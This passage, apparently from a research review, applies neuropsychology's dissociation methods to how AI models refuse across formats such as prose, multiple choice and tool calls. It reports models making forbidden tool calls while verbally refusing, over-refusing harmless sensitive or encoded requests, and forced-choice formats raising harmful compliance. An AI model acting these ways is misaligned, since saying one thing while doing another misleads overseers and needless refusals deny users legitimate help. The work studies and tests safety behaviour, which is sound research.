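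Kadlec and van Rooij consider more generally which models a reversed association rules out. They distinguish six kinds of two-process model. The tasks can share neither process, one or both, and the processes can either vary independently or be related so that one determines the other. If performance on each task is monotonic in each process it depends on, a reversed association rules out a single-process model but none of the six two-process models. The pattern could therefore occur even if refusal in both formats depends on both processes, rather than each format having its own module.

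Dunn and Kirsner claimed that the two processes must at least be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij refute this with a counterexample in which one process has strength p and the other has strength −p². Performance on one task is their sum, p − p², which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on a second task always rises with p, plotting one task against the other gives a curve that turns back, even though p alone determines performance on both. Something similar could happen with refusal if more capable models had both a stronger harm signal and a stronger tendency to complete tool calls. A broken curve therefore shows only that either more than one quantity varies or a single quantity has opposing effects.

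Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, goes further and takes a reversed association as evidence for more than one module, given that each measure is monotonic. But Henson defines a module as having a single output that every measure reflects in a fixed way, so changing one threshold is enough to rule out a single module. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, object that terms such as "process" and "system" have no settled meaning. They imagine firing a cannonball while varying the angle of the barrel, the amount of gunpowder and the weight of the ball, and recording the ball's maximum height, time in the air and distance traveled. Two quantities are enough to predict all three measurements. Yet one person could reasonably see the flight as a single process governed by Newton's laws, while another sees two processes, one setting the ball's speed and the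 other its direction. A third might also count two processes, but mean vertical and horizontal motion.

Ashby and Bamber then propose their own definition of a single system, in which changing any parameter affects performance on both tasks or on neither. A model with a threshold that applies only to tool calls would not be a single system, even if prose and tool calls shared everything else. Ashby and Bamber prove that, leaving aside plots with flat or vertical stretches, any state-trace plot that a single-system model produces could also come from some multiple-system model, and vice versa. State-trace analysis can therefore show how many quantities vary, but not how many systems there are. This reading is safer for predicting whether a repair in prose will carry over to tool calls, because that depends on which quantity the repair changes.

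Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They trained small recurrent networks, which feed some of their earlier activity back in as input, to predict sequences made up of two symbols. The third symbol in each group of three matched the first under one rule and differed from it under the other. The networks differed only in their learning rate (0.15 or 0.4), which controls how much each error changes the connections. The researchers plotted learning of one rule against learning of the other and expected a single curve. The two rates instead gave separate curves, even though most psychologists would call the recurrent network one system. In a simpler network with one layer of adjustable connections and no feedback, the results at both rates fell on a single curve. This is probably because a higher rate affects the recurrent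 network's several layers and its feedback unequally, but affects the simpler network in much the same way as more training.

An unbroken curve is even weaker evidence. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, defend the method but say that it is "not a magic bullet". Several quantities can produce a single curve if whatever the experimenter varies changes them together. For example, if a developer trained models with different amounts of safety data that covered prose and tool calls equally, two entirely separate mechanisms could strengthen together, and all the models would lie on one rising curve. Dunn and colleagues suggest varying other things as well, because with each addition it becomes less plausible that two quantities just happen to change together.

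A single dissociation is compatible with a monotonic curve. If an ablation reduces refusals in prose but not in tool calls, the point moves horizontally, and a curve that never falls can still pass through it. Ashby and Bamber make this objection to a reanalysis of 28 studies of how people learn categories, which found single monotonic curves almost everywhere and concluded that many of the dissociations had disappeared. The studies had been looking for single dissociations, and a monotonic curve doesn't show whether one is present.

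The invented lesion results in the previous section pass the stronger test. Both refusal rates fall from the intact model to copy A. From copy A to copy B, the rate in prose rises and the rate in tool calls falls, so no monotonic curve can relate the two rates. Chater's blisters could still produce this pattern, because blistering on two patches of skin can vary separately within one motor system.

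### Ceilings and noise

Refusal rates cannot go above 100%, and this limit distorts comparisons between formats. Suppose a model's refusal rate is σ(h − 1) in prose and σ(h − 2) in tool calls, where h is the strength of the harm signal. The two curves are equally steep and differ only in their thresholds. When h is 0, the model refuses 27% of requests in prose and 12% in tool calls, a gap of 15 points. The gap is 24 points when h is 1.5 and only 7 points when h is 4. A developer who strengthened the harm signal from 1.5 to 4 would see the gap shrink by more than two-thirds, even though the thresholds had not changed.

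Ceiling effects also hide the shape of the curves. Bates and colleagues point out that when healthy volunteers rarely make an error on either of two tests, their scores cluster near 100%, so researchers can learn almost nothing about how performance declines when capacity is lower. Requests that nearly every model refuses in prose cause the same problem. Including less blatant requests, which models refuse some of the time, would spread the points out.

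The groups' refusal rates must also overlap. Suppose one group of models refuses 20% to 40% of requests in prose and another refuses 70% to 90%, and the second group also refuses more often in tool calls. If each group follows its own rising curve, a single rising curve can always join them across the gap, so the plot can't show whether both groups lie on the same curve. Yeates and colleagues list this among the cases in which state-trace analysis gives no answer.

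Noise can cause the opposite mistake, making the curve appear to break when it doesn't. Suppose a researcher measured Models 1 and 3 on 100 requests each and treated the requests as independent. The difference in prose, 62% against 75%, would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, and the difference in tool calls, 12% against 5%, about 4 points. Each difference is roughly twice its standard error, and both must be real for the curve to break. With 1,000 requests, the standard errors would fall to about 2 points and 1 point, and the break would be clear.

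Looking for a double dissociation by eye is riskier, because a patient with equally severe deficits on two tasks may still score better on one by chance. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) found that the conventional criteria very often wrongly reported a dissociation in such patients, though stricter criteria by Crawford and Garthwaite kept the error rate acceptable. For refusal, the equivalent precaution is to test the difference between formats directly, rather than only show that a model falls below some cutoff in one format and not in the other.

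### Comparing a gap with the normal correlation

Even a gap too large to be noise may not be unusual for two scores that correlate as closely as these normally do. Bates and colleagues imagine police looking for a "very unusual" criminal who must be either Fred or Charlie. Fred is near the average on two traits, while Charlie has extreme scores on both. If the traits are unrelated, Charlie is the obvious suspect. If their correlation is 0.9, Fred is more unusual because his two scores don't match, while Charlie's go together as expected.

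The same reasoning applies to models, as some invented numbers illustrate. Convert refusal rates in each format to standard scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the average model. If the two scores have correlation r, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(2 − 2r)

Suppose a model scores 0.7 standard deviations above average in prose and 0.7 below in tool calls, a difference of 1.4. If the correlation r between the formats is 0, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.41, so this model is ordinary. If r is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the same difference is more than three standard deviations from the expected value of zero. A model that scores 2 standard deviations above average in both formats has no difference to explain, even though both scores are extreme.

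Bates and colleagues examined 157 patients' scores on tests of naming objects and naming actions, which had a correlation of 0.84. They first defined a dissociation as a score at least one standard deviation above average on one test and at least one below on the other. If the tests had been unrelated, nine or ten patients should have met this definition, but none did. They then drew an ellipse that should contain 90% of patients, given the correlation. Ten patients fell outside it, and seven of those were above average on one test and below average on the other.

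A straight-line correlation can still mistake a resource artifact for a dissociation. Models on the invented curve follow a single rule, but that rule is strongly curved, so some of them lie far from any straight line through the group. Bates and colleagues suggest transforming the scores so that the relationship becomes straight. Log odds do this exactly for the invented models:

ln(t / (1 − t)) = 4 ln(p / (1 − p)) − 4

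After this transformation, Models 1 and 2 lie on the line and Model 3 does not.

The correlation also depends on the choice of models, and a small group gives a poor estimate. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only eight models. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Noisy measurements also weaken the correlation, so two refusal rates may look independent only because they were measured unreliably. Randomly damaged copies of one model would provide a larger comparison group, but they would show what is unusual for that model, not for chat models in general.

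Bates and colleagues would choose the definition of a dissociation that best predicts something beyond the two scores, such as where a patient's injury is or how the patient performs on other tests. They do not think any one definition is correct. For refusal, one could check whether models with unusual gaps between the two scores on one set of requests also have them on a new set, and whether ablating the same components affects these models differently from others.

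## Simulated damage to networks with a single route

Neuropsychologists can't look inside a patient's mind to check whether a double dissociation has led them to the right components, but researchers can check this in an artificial system whose wiring they know. They damage the system, infer its structure from its failures, and compare that with the real structure. Most of these tests have used small neural networks, in which simple units pass activity along adjustable connections from an input layer, through hidden units, to an output layer. Many of the networks are single-route models, in which all tasks use the same units and connections. If damage to a single-route model can produce a double dissociation, the same pattern in refusal is weaker evidence for separate safety mechanisms.

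### Opposite deficits in one reading network

Bullinaria cites two patients with opposite reading difficulties. CAV read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so the simplest kind of resource artifact can't explain the pattern.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a similar double dissociation in a network with no separable components. The network, taken from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), had learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Letters activated features of meaning, which then activated speech sounds. A loop of connections from the meaning units to a group of "clean-up" units and back helped the network settle on a word's exact meaning.

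Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the network therefore used the loop more effectively for concrete words and depended less on the connections leading forward from the letters. Removing some of those forward connections mainly impaired its performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its performance on concrete words.

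Plaut's network is a working example of the point Chater made with blisters. Concrete and abstract words both used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. Bullinaria accepts the result and disputes only whether the two damaged sites should be called "modules", adding that researchers might do better to stop using the word. The effect of a repair depends on how much the sites overlap. Strengthening the loop would probably help both kinds of words, but concrete words more.

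Refusal could work the same way. A request in ordinary prose might contain many cues that it is harmful, while the same request written as a tool call might contain few. If some components combine many weak cues and others respond to a single strong one, damaging one group or the other could produce opposite deficits in the two formats, even though both formats use all of the components.

### Double dissociations by chance

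Lesions of the same size in the same network can also have quite different effects. Plaut warned that this variation makes it risky to draw conclusions from single patients. Juola and Plunkett studied the variation in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (1998). They trained a single-route network to produce the plurals of English nouns and the past tenses of verbs, then lesioned it 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of the connections from the intact network.

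Before damage, the network was correct on 99% of regular nouns, 97% of regular verbs, 90% of irregular verbs and 77% of irregular nouns. Juola and Plunkett expressed each score after damage as a percentage of these baselines. For each kind of word, the scores formed a lopsided bell curve, with most lesions causing moderate impairment and a few causing very little or a great deal. Scores on different kinds of words were only partly correlated, so some lesions left the network much better at irregular nouns than at regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Someone who compared one network from each extreme would see a double dissociation, even though the lesions were equally severe and every word used the same route.

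Juola and Plunkett compare this to a neurologist examining patients in an emergency ward. Most patients have an uninteresting mixture of symptoms, and the few who are described in journals have surprising combinations, so published cases come disproportionately from the tails of the distribution.

Some of the spread in this experiment probably comes from coarse measurement. The intact network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so gaining or losing a single noun moved its score by 5 points. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training when the network made the most errors, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. Double dissociations of this kind should be rarer in a well-trained network with a longer test.

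The same selection that occurs in journals could mislead researchers studying refusal if they ablate hundreds of sets of components and report the two most selective results. They should compare these results with those from randomly damaged copies of the model. They should also choose the components using one set of requests and count refusals on another.

### An electrical circuit with real modules

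Plaut's network and the word network had no modules. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, asked whether double dissociations reveal the right modules in a system that has them. They used a simple memory circuit from digital computers, which receives a stream of *a*s and *b*s and performs two tasks. In repetition, it passes on each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it holds one letter and ignores the letters that follow.

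Chater and Ganis worked out the effects of 30 lesions, such as a cut wire or a broken component. Five lesions spoiled only repetition, nine spoiled only rehearsal, and 16 spoiled both. The obvious inference is that the circuit has one module for repetition, another for rehearsal, and a switch that chooses between them.

The circuit consists of a few logic gates, each of which combines signals by a simple rule, and has no such modules. Roughly, one half controls whether new input gets in, and the other half stores the current letter. Both tasks use both halves. Chater and Ganis point out that the double dissociation seems to count against this description, even though it is correct, because damage to either half should impair both tasks.

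It doesn't always do so, because a gate can break in several ways. Cutting a wire in the storage loop, for example, leaves the circuit able to pass letters on but not to hold them. Other damage prevents the circuit from clearing a stored *b*. In repetition, its output then sticks at *b* after the first *b* arrives, although it can still hold a single letter. Lesions that spare the same share of a gate's normal responses can have very different effects on the two tasks, so damage to the circuit is not simply the loss of some amount of a resource.

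The circuit's modules correspond to operations (letting a letter in and storing it), not to tasks. A language model could similarly have one module that detects harm and another that decides how to respond, with both serving every format. Certain kinds of damage might still produce opposite failures in prose and in tool calls. An experimenter who inferred from these failures that each format had its own module would misidentify the modules, even though the model was modular.

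### Network size and the order of learning

Bullinaria and Chater objected in 1995 that some of the double dissociations in early simulations came from using very small networks. When a network has few hidden units, one unit may contribute so much to an output that removing it spoils some items and spares the rest, which makes that unit a module in its own right. As they enlarged the networks so that each unit contributed only a little, the double dissociations became single ones, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular items. This happened whether they removed units or connections, shrank all the connections, or added noise to them.

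Bullinaria later compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task. In the smaller network, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total, because other contributions canceled them. In the larger network, few contributions exceeded the total. Avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as a network needs to learn the task.

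Experiments by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, fit this explanation. The researchers gave one of Bullinaria and Chater's tasks to 20 networks with only 16 hidden units each. The networks had to copy eight binary digits, but flip the last three if the first four were all 0 or all 1. The researchers then removed one hidden unit at a time. In the average network, about five of the 16 lesions harmed the exceptions (flipping) more than the main rule (copying), and about four did the reverse.

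In the network that Medler and colleagues described in detail, ten units each encoded a single input digit, and removing one of them mainly affected performance on the main rule. Three others encoded the exceptional patterns. The network had learned this specialization without anyone building it in. But the errors caused by removing a unit were a poor guide to what that unit did. In a network trained on logic problems, removing one unit caused errors only on "if ... then" problems, yet that unit also responded to "not both ... and" problems. Medler and colleagues concluded that a double dissociation requires some specialization inside a network, but that behavior alone would have led them to describe that specialization incorrectly.

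The order in which larger networks lose items follows from how they learn. Bullinaria illustrates this with a partly trained reading network and the word *tint*. More training on *dint* improved the network's pronunciation of *tint*, because both words need the same changes to the connections. Training on *pint*, which needs an opposite change, made it worse, and training on the unrelated *comb* had little effect. Regular words therefore reinforce one another. Frequent words also improve faster, because the network adjusts its connections for them more often. Items that a network learns quickly end up furthest from the point at which it makes errors, so they survive the most damage.

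This is consistent with Juola and Plunkett's results. Nouns and regular forms also survived better on average in their network, in line with how often they occurred in training. Bullinaria and Chater described the average effect of damage, while Juola and Plunkett described the spread around that average. The spread should shrink as each connection matters less.

If the average effect of damage always runs in one direction, a dissociation in the other direction is informative even on its own. After damage, Bullinaria's single-route reading networks resemble the patient KT, even rhyming *pint* with *mint*, but they don't resemble WB, who could read words but not non-words. Chater agrees that this single dissociation challenges some networks of this type.

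### Frequent exceptions and rare regular items

Bullinaria found an exception to the claim that large single-route networks produce only single dissociations. The work began with a conflicting result from 1993, when Virginia Marchman damaged a network that produced past tenses and found that irregular verbs survived better than regular ones. However, the irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often in training. Bullinaria argued that Marchman had mistaken an effect of frequency for one of regularity.

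To separate the two, Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items and varied how often each kind appeared. When irregular items appeared 20 times as often as regular ones, the network learned them faster and lost them later as damage increased. By adjusting this ratio, Bullinaria could make either kind more fragile than the other.

At a ratio of about 30, light damage mainly affected the rare regular items, while heavy damage mainly affected the frequent irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections also took effect at different rates. With particular amounts of each kind of damage, two copies of the network showed a full double dissociation, in which each copy did better than the other on one kind of item.

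This required a careful balance of frequency against regularity, and Bullinaria asks whether a similar balance occurs in real life. It might in language, because rare irregular words tend to drop out of use or become regular, leaving mostly frequent ones.

### Retraining after damage

Patients often partly recover before anyone tests them, and a damaged network can also recover if its training continues. Bullinaria expected relearning to exaggerate many dissociations, because the items a network first learned most easily are also the easiest to relearn.

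A simulation of surface dyslexia, KT's disorder, had this result in a single-route network trained on 2,998 one-syllable English words. Immediately after damage, the network read rare irregular words somewhat worse than other words, but the difference was much smaller than in patients with severe surface dyslexia. With 75% of its hidden units removed, it read every kind of word very poorly. After 600 more rounds of training on the original words, it again read nearly all common words and 95% of rare regular words, but only about half of rare irregular ones. Just under 70% of its errors on irregular words came from applying the regular rules, as in surface dyslexia.

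Gradual damage widened the difference further. When the network lost 1% of its input connections at a time and was retrained after each loss, at one point it read 96% of frequent irregular words correctly but only 25% of rare ones.

The strong dissociation in this network came at least as much from the retraining as from its original structure. This violates subtractivity, the assumption that damage only takes something away. It also matters for refusal experiments in which developers ablate part of a model and then train it further to restore its fluency. If that training contained many ordinary conversations and few tool calls, refusal might return unevenly. Experimenters should therefore count refusals both before and after any retraining.

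### Lesions in large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) produced double dissociations by choosing which neurons to damage. They tested six models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Bullinaria and Chater's argument might suggest that damage could produce only single dissociations in today's language models, because they are vastly larger than the networks described above.

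For each task, they prepared pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's contribution as

a = (z − z′) × g

where z and z′ are the neuron's activity on the two problems, and g is how sensitive the model's preference for the correct answer is to that activity. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two problems and the difference affects the answer. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another task, replaced their activity with the values they would have had on the other problem of the pair.

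| Source of the ablated neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss of accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of other kinds. The language and formal-reasoning rows form a double dissociation, and the pattern held in all six models and with other cutoffs for choosing neurons. GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, showed only a division between language and everything else. It could represent what the words in the problems meant but couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, so Han and colleagues argue that the finer divisions reflect kinds of reasoning and not just different vocabulary.

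These results are compatible with Bullinaria and Chater's, because random damage affects all kinds of neurons at once and can miss a specialization that targeted damage reveals. The results also do not show four wholly separate systems. The top neurons for two tasks of the same kind overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds, and most ablations did at least slight damage elsewhere.

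The finding most relevant to refusal is that arithmetic problems written in digits and in words relied largely on the same neurons, so changing a task's format does not by itself bring in a different mechanism. This is modest evidence that refusal in different formats could also share a mechanism. But a model is trained on arithmetic in many formats, and it may have been trained on refusal mostly in one.

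In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) did blunter damage to five models with about a billion parameters each, setting a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one part of one layer to zero. They then had another language model check 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

Damage to attention heads and damage to the neuron layers caused symptoms about equally often (in 56.8% and 59.4% of responses), but the symptoms differed. Damage to the neuron layers more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention heads had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms. These differences were small, but Roll and colleagues found them across model families. The symptoms had little resemblance to human aphasia. Damaged models got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4%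 of responses, compared with 10.9% of the human texts, and their meaning was unclear far less often.

When Roll and colleagues damaged a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms. Symptoms appeared clearly only when they damaged several layers together. A large model may have enough redundancy to hide the loss of a component that normally contributes to a task, so an ablation that leaves refusals unchanged is weak evidence that the component plays no part in them. In another case, a damaged model asked to describe a harmless scene drifted off topic and then wrote that it could not fulfill the request. Damage can evidently produce the words of a refusal when there is nothing to refuse, so refusal studies need to test damaged copies on harmless requests too.

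### When the two scores are not independent

Scores can also be related for reasons that have nothing to do with a model's mechanisms. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) asked whether language models have a counterpart to the human double dissociation between reading and writing. After brain damage, some people can no longer read but can still write, and others show the reverse. Saldaña Ulloa counted a model as comprehending a word if it gave the correct form a higher probability than a competitor, and as producing the word if it wrote the correct form when always choosing the most probable token.

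For single-token words, this test could not have found a model that produced a word without comprehending it, because a token that is more probable than every other token in the vocabulary is also more probable than the one competitor. One half of the double dissociation was therefore impossible, whatever the model's internal structure.

Saldaña Ulloa then ablated parts of the models and compared how much this damaged graded scores for the two abilities, but this method also failed. A few ablations did such extreme damage that the comparison depended on how the scores were scaled. Both scores also included the probability of the correct word, which explained most of their variation and made them rise and fall together. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the measures of dissociation and coupling, along with a related measure of separation between parts of a model, and published the reasons.

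The same mistake is easy to make with refusal. Suppose a researcher scores one prompt in two ways, by whether a refusal is the model's most probable reply and by whether a refusal is more probable than one particular compliant reply. Every prompt that passes the first test also passes the second, so the scores cannot dissociate in both directions. Using a separate prompt for each format avoids this problem, but the scores can still share a term. If both depend on the probability of the same refusal phrase, a change that only makes the phrase less probable will lower both scores and may look like damage to a shared safety mechanism.

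### Frequency as a hypothesis about refusal

The simulations suggest that a network with only one route could still show format gaps. If most refusal training examples are prose, then refusal in prose is the frequent item and refusal in tool calls is the rare one. The network would adjust its connections for prose more often and so learn to refuse more firmly there. This hypothesis extends results from small networks to large models, and it assumes a mix of formats in refusal training that may not hold for every developer. Meta's safety work on tool use concentrated on web search, which is at least consistent with the hypothesis.

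As an invented example, suppose a model refuses whenever the push toward refusal is greater than 2, and training has produced a push of 8 for harmful requests in prose and 3 for the same requests in tool calls. The intact model refuses in both formats. If damage halves all the connections that carry this push, it falls to 4 in prose and 1.5 in tool calls, and the model refuses only in prose. If training had included even fewer tool-call examples, the push in tool calls might have reached only 1.5, and the model would have a format gap without any damage, as Llama-3.1-8B does.

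Developers also train models to carry out many harmless tool calls, which could widen the gap. If the network processes harmful tool calls similarly, each harmless example may weaken refusal of the harmful ones, just as practice on *pint* worsened performance on *tint*.

In this example, no uniform weakening could make the model refuse only in tool calls, so frequency alone predicts a single dissociation. Bullinaria's exception shows how a double dissociation might arise. Tool calls follow rigid patterns, while prose requests vary widely in wording, so refusals might be rare but regular in tool calls and frequent but irregular in prose. If frequency and regularity were balanced in the right way, different kinds of damage to one network could produce opposite deficits.

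A useful experiment would train copies of one model with the same number of tool-call refusals but different numbers of prose refusals. The extra prose examples should raise refusals in tool calls at least a little if the formats share a route, as practice on *dint* improved *tint*, and leave them unchanged if the mechanisms are fully separate. Adding tool-call refusals to the training data would be a weaker test, because the gap could shrink even if tool calls had a separate mechanism, which would also improve with practice.

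## Behavioral tests of the same request in different formats

Researchers can measure a format gap without access to a model's weights. These black-box studies have covered many commercial and downloadable models, and they leave little doubt that format gaps are common and sometimes very large. But few of the studies vary only the format, and the apparent cases of opposite failures in two models all have simpler explanations than separate mechanisms.

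### The measured gaps

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested 14 models on 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English. They compared the open question with multiple-choice versions in which all four options were harmful. Language-model judges decided whether each reply gave harmful help, and the researchers settled any disagreements. Every model complied more often in the forced-choice version than with the open question, in both languages. These are some of the results in English:

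| Model | Compliance with the open question | Compliance in forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 70.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 88.7% |

Subtracting these compliance rates from 100% would overstate refusal, because a reply that consists only of an option letter counts as neither compliance nor refusal. But the models did more than pick letters. In English, the share of replies that the judges found to contain usable harmful detail also rose, from an average of 5.0% across models to 51.7%.

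The size of the gap also depends on whether the questions are human-written or model-generated. GPT-5 complied with no more than 1.7% of the human-written Chinese questions in any format. On Chinese questions it had generated itself, it complied with 5.3% of the open versions and 82.7% of the forced-choice versions.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. They sent models the same text with or without a blank image attached. On harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as privacy or self-harm, the image raised refusals from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Refusals hardly changed in a fourth commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On everyday instructions, refusals rose by two percentage points or less in three of the four models. Each condition used 100 prompts,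 and the image file was the same for every prompt, so it carried no information about any particular request.

*Mind the GAP* compares a model's words with its tool calls in the same interaction, so it does not measure a format gap in the strict sense. Over 17,420 runs, it placed six models in simulated jobs in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, with tools that could reach confidential records. When the models were told to use tools freely, 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verbal refusals came with a forbidden call. The rate was 34% to 53% for four other models and highest for GPT-5.2. Even when told to check that each action was authorized, the models made a forbidden call while verbally refusing in 219 runs.

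An advantage of this design is that the model's words and actions respond to exactly the same request. Its weakness is that the scorer looked for a refusal only in the final message, after all the tool calls had ended. In a third of the runs, a monitoring program blocked forbidden calls and sent the model a denial, so some of the verbal refusals may only have repeated that denial.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compares multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 matched questions, using 4,400 responses from five models. This experiment was exploratory and separate from the paper's main study of scaffolds (programs that divide a task among several calls to a model), which was preregistered, meaning that its hypotheses and methods were published in advance. Open-ended answers scored higher on safety by 4.8 points for social bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy,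 the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They scored 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. None of these tests measures refusal, so they are only indirect evidence that format affects it.

### Changes in content and wording

A multiple-choice version of a harmful question contains four harmful answers that the open version lacks. To test how much these matter, Chen and colleagues removed the options but kept the rest of the wording, and GPT-4o's compliance in Chinese fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. In another test, they kept the harmful question but replaced the options with harmless ones. The four models they tested still usually chose an option, but the share of replies with usable harmful detail fell from 27–71%, depending on the model, to 2% or less. The demand to choose is therefore not enough to produce the gap between the two versions. The harmful options also contribute,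 so part of the gap comes from a difference in content rather than format.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as a change of format. Rewording a multiple-choice prompt to request more procedural detail lowered Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 78% to 6% in Chinese, but only from 70% to 50% in English. A researcher testing in Chinese would have found a gap of about 70 points between formats with one wording and no gap with the other.

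Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash without attaching an image. Adding a bare instruction to respond to the text raised the model's refusals of harmless sensitive questions from 14% to 24%, and mentioning a possible attachment raised them to 40%. Using the word "image" made no difference. They also ruled out input length as the cause in another model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Padding the text with neutral sentences left refusals at or below the original 54%, while blank images that took up about as much of the input raised them to 73–86%.

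One remedy is to write several versions of each format and treat wording as a source of variation, as researchers already do with the choice of questions. If the gap in refusal rates between two formats is no larger than the usual gap between two wordings of one format, the results show no effect of format.

### Formats that leave no room to refuse

A model asked to choose from four options may have no valid way to decline. Chen and colleagues added a fifth option, to refuse. In English, this reduced compliance from 34.3% to 1.3% in GPT-4o, from 66.0% to 1.0% in Qwen3-Max and from 96.7% to 6.7% in DeepSeek-V3.2. Compliance fell much less in Llama-3.1-8B, from 70.0% to 64.7%, and the model chose the new option only 2% of the time.

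For every model in this test except Llama, the result suggests that the model could still recognize the harm in the new format. It also fits the competition arrangement, because a refusal option lets the model refuse while still giving a valid answer. But the option also indicates that refusing is appropriate. A general safety instruction without a refusal option reduced GPT-4o's compliance by the same amount, so the lack of that option may not have been the main reason for compliance.

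Chen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones paired with answers. On 60 new harmful questions, compliance fell from 65% to zero, and the model refused none of the new harmless ones. An earlier attempt without the harmless examples had made the model refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. The researchers tested the trained model only on multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show whether the training also changed how often it refuses open questions.

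Tool-call tests have the opposite problem, because a model can appear to refuse by doing nothing. *Mind the GAP* counts any run without a forbidden call as safe, whatever the reason. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%, but Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2's safe rate rose from 21% to 50% when the instructions encouraged tool use, mostly because it then used fewer tools. Looking only at runs with a call probably overcorrects, since a model would also refuse by not using a tool. Adding harmless tasks that need the same tools would help distinguish refusal from inactivity, because a model that was selectively refusing would still use the tools for the harmless tasks.

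### Scoring and chance

Gringras attributes the differences of 5 to 20 points to format and scoring together, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

Refusals are especially easy to misjudge. In the main study, a keyword scorer and a language-model judge classified 11,622 responses to harmful and borderline requests, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One apparent effect on DeepSeek V3.2 was a 14.2-point fall by the keyword scorer's labels but a 3.6-point rise by the judge's. Gringras attributes such errors to long, step-by-step replies, which the keyword scorer misclassified as partial compliance. Keywords did much better in *Mind the GAP*, where they agreed with a judge on 97% of a sample of replies. A scorer that works in one format may therefore fail in another, so researchers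 need to check it against human labels in each.

Judges can also mislabel replies. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied requests disguised with a character-level encoding. Models often answered by repeating the encoded text. The judge was instructed to count such replies as refusals and did so every time, even though repeating a request does not decline it. A second judge, meant to detect successful attacks, wrongly reported success in 61% to 70% of replies to ordinary harmless requests.

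Chance is a smaller problem for the widest gaps. A rate near 50% measured on 300 requests has a margin of error of almost 6 points, and many of the gaps in multiple choice are several times that. Chance matters more in comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues estimated that if four identical models each answered 100 plain harmful requests, their highest and lowest refusal rates would typically differ by 8 points. Repeating a test on the same model changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts, even with settings meant to make its replies repeatable.

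### Why harmless requests matter

When requests were encoded, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on harmful requests and on 100 harmless requests on matching subjects, both in plain text and encoded. The model refused 92% of the harmful requests in plain text and 99% when encoded. It refused 10% of the harmless requests in plain text and 99% when encoded. Most attack studies use only harmful requests and treat a high refusal rate as a good sign. By that measure, the rise from 92% to 99% looks like an improvement.

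Much of this came from a sentence in the prompts announcing that the requests were encoded. When the researchers added that sentence to harmless requests in ordinary, readable text, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 11% to 12%, and nearly all of its change on encoded requests came from the altered characters.

Including harmless requests can also reveal improvements that a test with only harmful requests would miss. Tülu 3 is a model with released versions from three successive stages of training. Between the first and last, its refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% on encoded harmful requests and from 79% to 48% on encoded harmless ones. Judged on the harmful requests alone, the model would have seemed slightly less safe, although it had become considerably better at telling the two apart.

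### Sensitivity and threshold

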